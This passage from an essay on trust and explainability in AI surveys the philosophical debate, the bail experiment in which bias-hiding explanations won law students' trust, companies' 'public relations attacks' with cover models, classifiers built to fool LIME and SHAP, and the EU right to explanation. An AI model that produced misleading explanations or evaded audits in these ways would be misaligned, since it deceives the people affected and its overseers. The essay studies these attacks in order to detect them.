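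One objection is that developers use explanations to find faults before a program reaches the hospital. Ferrario and Loi reply that tests of the repaired program then justify the doctor's trust, however the developers found the faults. This seems right, but their answer to another objection is less convincing. A doctor who has read explanations for a year and found nothing wrong might sensibly start to read fewer. They answer that past monitoring can't increase the trust she had while she was monitoring, and that explanations can increase later trust only if they have led to a more reliable program. But the trained physician in their own example earned his justified belief partly by discussing the AI's internal logic with the engineers who designed it, which sounds a lot like receiving an explanation. Their argument works better for explanations that doctors read case by case than for those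 they study in training.

The definition of trust is also disputed. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, ask why reliance should need constant monitoring when trust doesn't. People rely on lifts for years without monitoring them, so the absence of monitoring may not be what turns reliance into trust. And if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues hold, a doctor can trust a program and still read its explanations. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "trust" means, but Ferrario and Loi's further claim, that receiving an explanation doesn't by itself justify checking less, holds under either definition.

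### The dermatologist and his patient

Ferrario and Loi think explanations are more useful for the patient's trust. In their main example, an experienced dermatologist and an AI disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The dermatologist is tempted to overrule the AI but hesitates, because it is more accurate on average than physicians with his experience. He then sees from a saliency map that the pixels that contributed most to the AI's prediction are far from the lesion. Those pixels are unlikely to have anything to do with the disease, so he follows his own judgement.

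The explanation has lowered the doctor's trust in this output without making the AI more reliable. But the doctor and the AI together, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad, may now be more reliable, and the patient depends on the dyad. To trust AI in medicine, the public has to trust doctors not to trust it completely. Explainability can also serve as a rough sign that a dyad is reliable, because there is little data on how well particular doctors work with particular systems, and hospitals are unlikely to show it to patients.

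Ferrario and Loi offer this as a hypothesis that researchers could test by measuring the dyad's accuracy. Whether it holds depends heavily on the explainer. As an invented example, suppose the dermatologist and the AI disagree on 100 lesions, and the AI is right on 60 and the dermatologist on 40. If he always deferred to the AI, they would get 60 right. A faithful explainer points away from the lesion on 30 of the AI's 40 errors and on only 10 of its 60 right answers. If he overrules the AI whenever this happens, they get 80 right. If the explainer instead pointed away from the lesion at random, on half of the images, the same rule would give them 50 right answers, fewer than if he had ignored the maps and always deferred.

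### Designing for trustworthiness

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, also doubt that explanations raise trust, but mainly because of experiments. They quote many papers that assume explainability is a suitable way to increase people's trust, and they reject this as a general claim. They cite Kizilcec and colleagues, who found that too much information eroded trust, and Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that explanations either made no difference to trust or reduced it. Some of the other evidence is weaker because it concerns whether people thought a system was fair or just, which researchers associate with trust but which isn't the same thing. They also acknowledge experiments in which explanations increased trust.

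They suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to increase trust in the system. The person may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may reveal a problem with the system, or the person may be unable to understand the explanation or use it to judge the system. Revealing a problem is hardly a failure, since the students who stopped trusting the wolf classifier had learned something true about it.

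Kästner and colleagues therefore ask designers to aim at trustworthiness. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if and only if it works properly in that context and the person would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it. "Works properly" is deliberately vague and covers more than the written requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody specified fairness. The second half of the definition makes trustworthiness depend partly on the person. A new cancer detector can be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it.

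Their reasons for putting trustworthiness first are mostly practical. Designers can influence how well a system works, but trust also depends on advertising, friends' opinions and people's earlier experience with similar systems. People may stop trusting a bad system after it fails, whereas a good system can gain trust over time. They also have a moral reason, since a racist system in a courtroom is likely to do harm whether or not the judge trusts it.

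Explanations still matter for the second half of the definition, because an accurate explanation can help justify the belief that a system works properly, even if it doesn't make anyone feel more trust. Ferrario and Loi would answer that tests already justify this belief. Which side is right seems to depend on the tests. In the LIME paper, explanations helped people recognize the flaw in a text classifier that did well on the standard test only because it relied on incidental features of the data. But Ferrario and Loi are surely right that a system with successes in many diverse cases deserves more confidence than an explainable one that developers have tested on a few small datasets. Accurate explanations add most where tests are narrow.

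### What justifies trust in the explanation

If an explanation justifies trust in a system, something has to justify trust in the explanation. Durán and Pozzi call this problem the transparency regress. For example, a bank might use a simple program to explain the loan decisions of a complicated one, with no guarantee that the explanations are correct. The simple program may miss an important mechanism, or the bank may prefer it because its reports favour the bank. A second explainer could explain the first, but the same doubts would apply to the second.

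Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop the regress. One is to keep adding explainers until one is simple enough for humans to inspect and audit. People would then have to show that the justification holds at every step back to the original model, and by then there would be so many explainers that the exercise would be useless. The other is to accept some explainer on faith, which leaves the question unanswered.

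The search for an explainer that people can inspect also has a problem that Durán and Pozzi don't mention. LIME's weighted sum of image patches is already simple enough to inspect, but nobody can tell by inspecting it whether it matches the model. An even simpler explainer would have the same defect.

They add that even a faithful explanation may not show that an output is correct. A program may label a mole as melanoma because it is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm across. A patient who knows this still doesn't know whether the label is right, or why moles of that kind should be dangerous.

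### Stopping at a track record

Computational reliabilism avoids the regress by doing without explanations. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's outputs if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces outputs of scientific value more often than not. They can learn that it is reliable from its technical performance, from the scientific knowledge and practice behind it, and from debate among the scientists who use its outputs. Durán and Formanek developed the view for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma later applied it to medical AI, so Durán has a stake in the debate that he and Pozzi survey.

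Durán and Pozzi give an example of such a debate. BenevolentAI, a machine-learning system for drug discovery, identified baricitinib as a promising drug against the effects of COVID-19. Favalli and colleagues pointed out that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system advised caution in those cases. Nobody needed to know how the algorithm had found the drug. But the scientists were examining the drug itself, so their debate supports this output more than it supports the next drug the system suggests.

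Durán and Pozzi discuss two weaknesses. A medical AI that misses one patient's cancer still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether physicians may go on relying on it as before. Researchers also rarely have every relevant indicator of reliability, so they can give too much weight to the few they have. A further weakness is that "more often than not" is a very low standard for diagnosing cancer. A track record also gives only a success rate. If an AI is right about 95 lesions in 100, the dermatologist still can't tell whether today's lesion is one of the other five, which is what he hoped to learn from the saliency map.

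The demand for a track record could be extended to the explainer, but a record of correct explanations requires cases in which somebody knows the real reasons for the model's outputs. Such cases are usually lacking, which *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) calls the ground-truth problem. Computational reliabilism can therefore justify trusting a system without an explanation, but offers little to someone who needs the explanation for its own sake, such as an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her.

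### Agreement between explainers

Without known answers, people can still compare one explainer with another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attributions at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly ignored differences in the numerical weights, because LIME and SHAP weights measure different quantities. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing it.

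Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|\text{top}_k(A)\cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

Rank agreement counts only the shared features that both methods rank in the same position. If one method lists debt, income and length of employment as the top reasons for a refusal, and another lists income, debt and age, feature agreement is two thirds but rank agreement is zero.

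Krishna and colleagues compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Both groups were small, but their members use these tools professionally, and ordinary users are unlikely to do better.

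In *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, LIME and two versions of SHAP still sometimes differ on the size or even the direction of a feature's influence, partly because they work differently. TreeSHAP uses the internal structure of a tree-based model, KernelSHAP estimates its values by sampling, and LIME fits a simple model near one input. Their results may differ where data are sparse or features interact, so a difference can show an analyst where to look more closely. On a German credit dataset, the methods gave similar patterns for loan duration and size. *XALIGN* treats this agreement as a practical indicator of robustness, but not as proof that the pattern is correct.

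Other researchers have tried to remove the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers one of the goals in training a model. This could produce a model that is easier to describe correctly, but it could also make agreement worthless as evidence, since the explainers would agree because training had made them agree. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combines several explanations into one and calculates a local robustness score to help decide whether an explanation deserves trust. Combining explanations can cancel errors that differ between methods, but an error they all share will remain.

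Schuster and Boge worry mainly about such shared errors. They draw on the biologist Richard Levins's saying that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they would have gone wrong in different ways. Suppose three explainers each have to name the most important of five features, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent and random, all three will name the right feature in 216 cases out of 1,000 and the same wrong one in only 4, so when all three agree they are right 98 per cent of the time.

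A common flaw might instead lead all three explainers to the same wrong feature in 200 of the 1,000 cases. If each is right 75 per cent of the time in the other 800, independently of the others, each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But the three agree on the right feature in about 338 cases and on a wrong one in about 201, so when they agree they are right only 63 per cent of the time, hardly more often than one explainer alone. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both designed to compute the same kind of value, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods.

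Schuster and Boge therefore require each method to be robust by itself first, which means that it gives consistent explanations across distinct but relevantly related cases. Agreement between different methods counts in favour of an explanation only if each method meets this requirement. In their view, robustness within each method and robustness across methods are both necessary.

Requiring robustness would exclude explainers that give very different reasons for two nearly identical loan applications. It may not address the case that worries them, because a method can be consistently wrong. For example, an explainer that highlights the animal's outline in every photo, whatever the classifier uses, is consistent. To expose it, researchers would have to change the classifier and see whether the explanation changes too, much as Jacovi and colleagues proposed to test trust by changing the system.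 Robustness is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it can't replace knowledge of the model's real reasons.

### When explanation runs out

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that people sometimes have to trust because nobody can explain the matter to them in the time available. Most researchers assume instead that people come to trust what they understand.

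In their model, an explainer knows a network of *N*<sub>R</sub> concepts, and the listener already knows *N*<sub>K</sub> of them. To explain an unfamiliar concept, the explainer has to find one that the listener shares and build a bridge from it. An engineer might explain a diagnostic program that combines many decision trees by comparing it to asking for second opinions, which every doctor understands. But the engineer doesn't know in advance which comparison will work, and tries one concept after another. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

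$$E(T)=\frac{N_R}{N_K+1}$$

If the explainer has 300 concepts and the listener shares 100 of them, the explainer needs about three attempts on average. If the listener shares only ten, the average is about 27.

Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they thought. Someone who starts out considering every possible number of shared concepts equally likely should give the first attempt a one in two chance of success. The chance falls to about one in three after one failure and one in seven after five. If the time each attempt takes is worth 15 per cent as much as the explanation, it is rational to give up after the fifth failure. Yet if the two shared ten concepts out of 300, five attempts would all fail about 84 per cent of the time, even though any of those ten might have made the explanation possible.

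Truong and colleagues make assumptions that favour successful explanation. In their model, both parties are honest and want the explanation to succeed, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long. Real networks of knowledge have fewer connections, which makes the search harder. More knowledgeable explainers also have more concepts to search through, so in this model the expertise that makes an AI system useful can make it harder to explain.

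By contrast, one assumption makes failure more likely, namely that the explainer learns nothing from a failed attempt except that the listener probably shares fewer concepts. A good teacher, or a chatbot that asks questions, would learn which concepts to try next. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong, although it is plausible that some explanations will fail for lack of time. When one does fail, the user can also reject the output or check it another way.

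Truong and colleagues regard trust as an inferior substitute for explanation, because a person who accepts a conclusion on trust can't adapt it to a new situation or pass it on well to others. They also warn that large language models can produce explanations that are compelling but spurious. If easy explanations lead people to trust a language model now, they could ask for fewer explanations later. The warning doesn't follow from the paper's mathematical model, which assumes an honest explainer, but the model does show how the danger could arise. The listener in it accepts any path from a familiar concept to the new one, so a false path would persuade her just as well as a true one.

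The proposed remedy is for AI systems to build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields, as calculators have in arithmetic. This leads back to computational reliabilism and the difficulty of identifying which outputs are wrong.

### Trusting people instead

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trust in AI systems at all. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) set out the reasoning behind such criticism in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. On this view, to be trustworthy, something must have the right motives, have goodwill or honour moral obligations. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or obligations, so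 the concept doesn't apply to them, and they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

The distinction matters when something goes wrong. A patient whose doctor lies to her can feel betrayed and demand an apology, but a driver whose car won't start can only be disappointed. Durán and Pozzi also report a political argument from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, that if people talk of trusting AI, companies may blame the system for harm they caused themselves. Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

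Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the notion of trustworthy AI, but to distinguish trust in AI from trust between people and connect it with the values in a system's design and use. This seems reasonable, because if trust means accepting vulnerability because one expects good outputs, the system doesn't need motives. But the critics' view offers another place for the regress to stop. A chain of explainers ends with the company that built them, which, unlike an algorithm, can be sued for a misleading explanation and has a reputation to lose.

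That gives people a reason to believe the company only if somebody can discover that an explanation was misleading, and for large models this is the ground-truth problem again. Durán and Pozzi add that developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do, so even an honest company may be unable to vouch for its system. Ferrario and Loi suggest that new institutions could audit pairs of doctors and AI systems, but they wonder whether the public would still trust AI much under that kind of control.

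## The bail experiment and explanations that hide a model's bias

An explanation can match a model's outputs and still leave out the reason people would most want to know. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested how such explanations affect trust. They built a bail model that used race and gender, produced explanations of it that mentioned neither, and asked law students whether they would deploy the model.

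Police in the United States arrest more than 10 million people a year. Soon after each arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, judges should release only defendants who they believe won't flee or commit another crime, so the decision depends on a prediction, which a model can supply. The judge may then read an explanation of the model's prediction to find out whether race influenced it.

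### Why perfect fidelity isn't enough

Suppose a model rates every Black defendant as risky and every white defendant as safe, and uses no other information. An explainer sums it up in the rule "risky if jailed before". For six invented defendants, the model and the rule give these ratings:

| Defendant | Race | Jailed before | Model's rating | Rule's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black | Yes | Risky | Risky |
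| B | Black | Yes | Risky | Risky |
| C | Black | Yes | Risky | Risky |
| D | White | No | Safe | Safe |
| E | White | No | Safe | Safe |
| F | White | No | Safe | Safe |

The rule has a fidelity of 100 per cent. In this group, every Black defendant has been in jail and no white defendant has, perhaps because the police patrol one neighbourhood more than others. A rule about jail records therefore gives the same results as a rule about race. But the rule isn't faithful, because jail records had no influence on the model.

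If someone changed defendant A's race in the file but not his jail record, the model would rate him as safe, while the rule would still rate him as risky. Fidelity does not measure this difference because it compares their outputs only on defendants' unaltered files.

A seventh defendant who is Black and has never been in jail would also expose the rule. But if only two defendants in every hundred broke the pattern, the rule would still have a fidelity of 98 per cent. A reader could see that something was wrong only in those two cases, and an average over all hundred would hide them.

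Lakkaraju and Bastani divide a model's inputs into desired features, which the user expects the model to use, prohibited features, which the user expects it to ignore, and features the user doesn't care about. They assume that a user will trust a model if its explanation includes the desired features, omits the prohibited ones and has high enough fidelity. Their Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation can agree with a model in every case and still be potentially misleading, meaning that the user would probably trust the model after reading the explanation but not after seeing the model itself.

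The proof uses two numbers that are always equal, one desired and one prohibited. The model outputs 1 if the prohibited number is zero or more, and the explanation outputs 1 if the desired number is zero or more, so their outputs always match. One such example is enough to prove the theorem, which is only that a misleading explanation with perfect fidelity can exist.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated, so a further theorem covers approximate matches. It implies that someone can find an innocent-looking explanation that disagrees with the model in no more than this share of cases:

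$$e+2r+a$$

Here *e* is the disagreement between the model and the best explanation of any kind. The best substitute model that uses no prohibited features disagrees with the original in a share *r* of cases, and *a* is the extra disagreement that arises if the explanation of the substitute must also look acceptable. The *r* counts twice because the proof goes from the original model to the substitute and back. If *e* and *r* are both 1 per cent and *a* is zero, there is an innocent-looking explanation with a fidelity of at least 97 per cent. The most important term is *r*, which is small when the permitted features together reveal the prohibited ones, as a postcode may reveal race.

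This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A method that selects rules only by fidelity gives the true rule and the jail rule the same score on the six defendants, so it may return either.

### What the law students saw

The experiment used records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. Lakkaraju and Bastani call their 47 participants domain experts, though all of them were still law students. Sixteen said they knew bail decisions in depth, and the other 31 had at least some familiarity with them.

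In a preliminary survey, the students said which features a bail model should use and which it should leave out. They most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court, and to leave out race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the features the students most wanted. It predicted the outcome correctly for 83 per cent of defendants in a separate test set. One of its rules rated Black men who paid no rent as risky.

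The model was a short list of rules, so some participants could read it in full. Their answers showed what people thought of the model when they knew how it worked. For the other participants, a program produced three explanations by searching for rules that matched the model's outputs, with limits on which features the rules could mention. One explanation rated a defendant charged with a felony as risky if he had missed a court date before and had at least one earlier arrest. A judge might give such reasons, but missed court dates had no influence on the model.

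Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each was randomly assigned to see either the model or one of the three explanations, along with that explanation's fidelity. Lakkaraju and Bastani told them beforehand that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, and gave them as much time as they wanted. The students then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and why.

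| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of them | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the misleading explanation made people 9.8 times more likely to trust the model. This compares the 88 per cent in the bottom row with the 9.1 per cent in the top row, where people saw the model's real rules (the rounded percentages give 9.7). Every group saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show how far the misleading one raised trust above what it would have been with none.

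One person's answer could also change the ratio a lot. Forty-one people in four groups makes about ten per group, and 9.1 per cent corresponds to one person in eleven. If one more person in that group had trusted the model, the ratio would have fallen to about five. Groups this small also cannot show that mentioning the wanted features helped, because the gap between 70 and 88 per cent amounts to about two people. The gap between 10 per cent and 70 or 88 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance. It also fits the students' written reasons, and their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in what they read.

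The students' reasoning was sound. Those who read about race and gender rejected the model, including those whose explanation wrongly listed jail terms among the factors it used. The others were not shown the model's bad reasons, so they couldn't recognise them. The warning about correlation didn't stop them from trusting the model, probably because it gave no hint that the explanation had left out race. Jacovi and colleagues would call their trust unwarranted, since the model was the same in every group and only the description changed. However, nobody's bail depended on the answers, and people who had to deploy a real model might have asked more questions.

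Lakkaraju and Bastani propose letting people ask questions about the model as one remedy. The six remaining students used an interactive explainer, where they could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model afterwards. Six people are too few to prove much, and the remedy also assumes that the explainer's answers are truthful. The company that chose to leave race out of a written explanation might also control the interactive one.

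### Explainers with an interest in the verdict

A bank that explains its own refusals may want to hide a feature its model uses because using it is illegal or embarrassing, or because competitors might copy it or customers might learn to manipulate it. The bank can do this without lying. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that tells a woman she would have got a loan with an income above $3,000, ten more years in her job and a loan $100,000 smaller. The bank deliberately doesn't tell her that she would also have got it if she were a man. Martens and colleagues call such explanations cherry-picked. If the bank had promised only recourse, it could claim to have kept its contract.

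Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare a company that explains its own decisions with a nightclub bouncer. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour won't admit it, because that would be illegal. He might blame a guest's white shoes instead. The guest knows that her shoes are white and that she was turned away, but she can't check whether he turns away everyone in white shoes, as he would if the shoes were the real reason.

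The same is true of a model on a company's server. A customer sends in her data and gets back a decision and an explanation. She can check that the explanation fits her data and agrees with the decision, but she can't learn from one reply how the model treats anyone else. Le Merrer and Trédan show how a company could exploit this in what they call a public relations attack. The company makes the decision with its real, discriminatory model. It then builds a second model that uses only permitted features and gives the same decision for this customer, and it explains the second model to her.

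Suppose a club turns away people in disguise if they are 60 or over, but admits younger ones. It tells a 62-year-old that it doesn't admit people in disguise, then tells a 49-year-old in the same disguise that she can come in because it allows disguises. Each explanation is acceptable by itself and neither mentions age, but the club has made up a different policy for each guest.

Such cover stories are easy to find, because for any one customer and a yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all the possible models that use only permitted features give the decision the company needs. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that nobody can detect the attack from a single explanation. Their proof assumes that the company always provides an explanation, makes it as complete as possible and keeps it consistent with the decision, but real companies can do less. Le Merrer and Trédan cite Andreou and colleagues,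 who found that the explanations behind Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button were incomplete and could be misleading.

### Comparing several answers

The two guests could expose the club by talking to each other. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair, meaning two people who are alike in every permitted feature but get different decisions. A model that uses only permitted features can't produce such a pair, so finding one proves that the company is hiding something. Le Merrer and Trédan also prove that every model that uses prohibited features has at least one incoherent pair among its possible inputs.

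Finding a pair may take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers and treated four features as prohibited: employment, sex/marital status, age, and foreign nationality. They gave each of 50 customers the prohibited features of each of the other 49 and checked whether the credit rating changed. The rating changed in 4.25 per cent of cases when they swapped all four features, and in 0.27 per cent when they swapped only sex/marital status.

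If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of finding an incoherent pair, the chance that *n* attempts all miss is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 4.25 per cent, this falls below 1 per cent after about 106 attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan give a higher figure, 160, for the same confidence, and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. They consider detection impractical for one person, which seems right because few applicants could submit 160 loan applications under different identities. But 160 tests would be a small job for a regulator or a consumer group. Even thousands of failed attempts wouldn't prove that the company is honest, although they would make widespread discrimination unlikely.

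*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019), an earlier version of the same work, connects the difficulty to the amount of discrimination. Suppose half of the favoured group gets loans and the other group gets them 80 per cent as often, the point below which a rule of thumb from US employment law suggests discrimination. If everyone accepted from the disadvantaged group would also be accepted as a member of the favoured one, 10 matched pairs in 100 would be incoherent. If the disadvantaged group got loans only 10 per cent as often, 45 pairs in 100 would be incoherent.

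The company can also make testing harder by limiting the number of requests, blocking customers who send too many, or detecting invented profiles. Users may not know which features to vary, because a system for choosing advertisements can use hundreds. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore suggest that people pool their results. They mention researchers who used 43 accounts to study how Uber raised its prices at busy times.

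Invented profiles are hard to avoid when features are closely correlated. No two of the six defendants in the table above have the same jail record but different races, so the real cases contain no incoherent pair. A tester would have to invent a Black defendant who had never been in jail.

Proxies cause a deeper problem, which Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately leave aside. If the bail model used postcodes to tell Black defendants from white ones, and postcodes counted as permitted, two defendants with the same permitted features would always get the same rating, so there would be no incoherent pair. An explanation that mentioned postcodes would also be faithful. To see the problem, a judge would have to know the racial makeup of the postcodes.

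Testers can find incoherent pairs from the decisions alone. The explanations are useful mainly because they commit the company to a claim that a test can contradict.

### What EU law requires

In Vienna, for example, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell her about the logic of the assessment. The firm objected that the logic was a trade secret.

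It had already told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit. But according to the Vienna court that later handled the dispute, the assessment used against her had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month. The explanation she got may therefore have described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

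The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to tell her. On 27 February 2025, the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a genuine right to an explanation of an automated decision about them. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that they can understand and contest the decision. Under the contract account, this is a contract for faithfulness, which a plausible description of some other calculation doesn't fulfil.

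A company must explain a decision even if the calculation is complicated. A complex formula isn't enough by itself, and neither is a description of every step, because most people couldn't understand them. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, might be enough. It added that if the firm's two results for CK differed, the firm had to explain how it had reached the one used against her.

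The Vienna court had also asked whether CK was entitled to verify the explanation. It feared that the right to an explanation would be worthless if she couldn't, since any company could provide incorrect information. An expert had recommended giving her the formula, the value assigned to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers. With the list, she could have compared her treatment with other people's, as the guests at the club could. The CJEU didn't require the list, and the explanation it does require is easier to understand than a formula but harder to check.

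If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved, as Austrian law did in principle.

Somebody independent then sees the material and, if they compare it with the explanation the customer received, might notice that the two don't match. But the ruling requires this step only when the company says that the information is protected, so a company that sends a false but plausible letter and claims no secret doesn't trigger it. Authorities can investigate such a company under their general powers, but they need a reason to suspect it, and a customer with a single plausible letter is unlikely to give them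 one.

The counterfactual that the Court suggested has a similar weakness. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. The bank that hid the role of gender from its customer would break this rule. But what it told her about income was true, so she couldn't tell that anything was missing.

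### Ways to check an explainer

Researchers have proposed several technical checks, most of which require access to the model. In an early one, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer. They also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. Both changes should alter a saliency map that depends on what a classifier has learned. For some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, randomising the upper layers hardly changed the map. These maps looked convincing partly because they traced the edges of objects, which a simple edge detector can do without any classifier.

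The checks can rule out an explainer whose output depends little on the model, but passing them shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way. The misleading bail explanation would probably pass an equivalent test. Scrambling the bail model would change its outputs, and the program would find different rules to match them, but both sets of rules could still leave out race.

Schuster and Boge require every method to be robust, which testers can check by changing the input slightly or running the explainer again. Martens and colleagues note that, even on identical inputs, an approximate version of SHAP can name different features as important when it starts from different random numbers. An applicant has little reason to trust an explanation that might change if the bank ran the explainer again. Lakkaraju and Bastani cite studies in which tiny changes to the input drastically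 altered the explanation.

But the misleading bail explanation would easily pass a robustness test, because it is the same list of rules for every defendant. A test that varied only permitted features might also miss the nightclub's deception, since the club could keep each guest's cover story stable. Varying age around 60 would expose the deception, but that amounts to looking for incoherent pairs. A faithful explainer can also fail a robustness test, because a model that changes its decision abruptly at a threshold needs different explanations on either side of it.

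Truthfulness metrics test more directly whether an explanation's claims hold. *Truthful Meta-Explanations* (Mollas et al., 2022) uses one to choose among and combine explanations from different methods. If an explanation claims that a feature counts towards a refusal, the metric checks whether changing that feature moves the model's output as claimed. This would expose the rule "risky if jailed before", because the model would still rate defendant A as risky if a tester deleted his jail record and left his race unchanged.

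The metric tests only the claims an explanation makes, so it can miss omissions. If the bail model used both race and jail records, an explanation that mentioned only jail records might get a perfect score. The bank's counterfactual about income would pass too. Choosing the most truthful of several explanations doesn't help much if they all leave out the same feature. Somebody also has to run the test on the model that made the decision. A company carrying out a public relations attack could submit its cover model instead, and the explanation would fit that model perfectly.

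Cryptography can prevent this substitution. Le Merrer and Trédan called for "provable explainability" in 2019 and knew of no existing example, although similar protocols already let customers verify that a cloud company was storing their files or had done a calculation correctly. *ExpProof* (Yadav and colleagues, 2025) provides a protocol for proving explanations made with versions of LIME. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which keeps the model secret but prevents the company from changing it later. With each explanation, the company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing anything else, that it ran the agreed version of LIME correctly on the committed model.

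If the proof also covers the decision, the company can no longer use one model to decide and then explain a different one. CK could have checked whether the score she received came from the calculation the phone company relied on. The company could also keep its formula secret, which would remove much of the conflict between explanations and trade secrets.

But the proof guarantees only that the company carried out the calculation as promised, and LIME can misdescribe a model even when it is run correctly. A company could design its model to cause this. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated when given data about real people but not when given the artificial variations that these methods use for testing. LIME often attributed the classifiers' decisions to harmless features. A company could commit to such a model, run LIME on it exactly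 as agreed, and attach a valid proof to every misleading explanation.

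## The butterfly and chest X-ray experiment and how people judge an explanation

The law students in the bail experiment saw how closely each explanation matched the model's outputs, but the match was above 97 per cent in every group, so the experiment couldn't show whether a low figure would have reduced their trust. Himabindu Lakkaraju, who co-wrote that study, later helped to test this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave people explanations with very high and very low match scores, and separately varied whether the explanations agreed with what people already knew about the subject.

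### Butterflies and lungs

Han and colleagues recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. The participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to help decide which image classifiers to recommend. They worked on three tasks, and the researchers controlled who was an expert in each.

One task was to tell male monarch butterflies from females, which have thicker veins and lack the males' black spots. The researchers taught this to the students but not to the doctors, which made the students the experts. In another task, both groups learned to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species with a line across its hindwings. The last task was to tell lobar pneumonia from a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. The researchers taught neither group this, but doctors learn it at medical school. Because the students were experts in one task and the doctors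 in another, the design can separate the effect of expertise from other differences between the groups.

Each task had four images. Participants first classified an image themselves, then saw an explanation of a model's prediction and rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). Han and colleagues told participants that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97 per cent accurate, but there were no models. The researchers drew the highlighted regions by hand in Adobe Illustrator and made up a score for each explanation, such as 0.05 or 0.95. The four images in each task covered every combination of a high or low score with a map that highlighted the right or wrong region.

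They call the score faithfulness and define it in terms of slightly altered copies of the input:

$$F=\frac{\text{number of copies } z \text{ for which } |f(z)-g(z)|<\delta}{\text{total number of copies}}$$

As in the formula for LIME, *f* is the model and *g* is the explanation, while *δ* is the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The score measures fidelity near one image. A real explanation could score 0.95 and still list the wrong factors, as the jail rule did for bail. Participants had no reason to suspect this, because their instructions presented the score as a measure of how well the explanation described the model.

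### What experts and laypeople went by

The table shows how much each change raised the average rating. An asterisk marks the results that Han and colleagues count as statistically significant.

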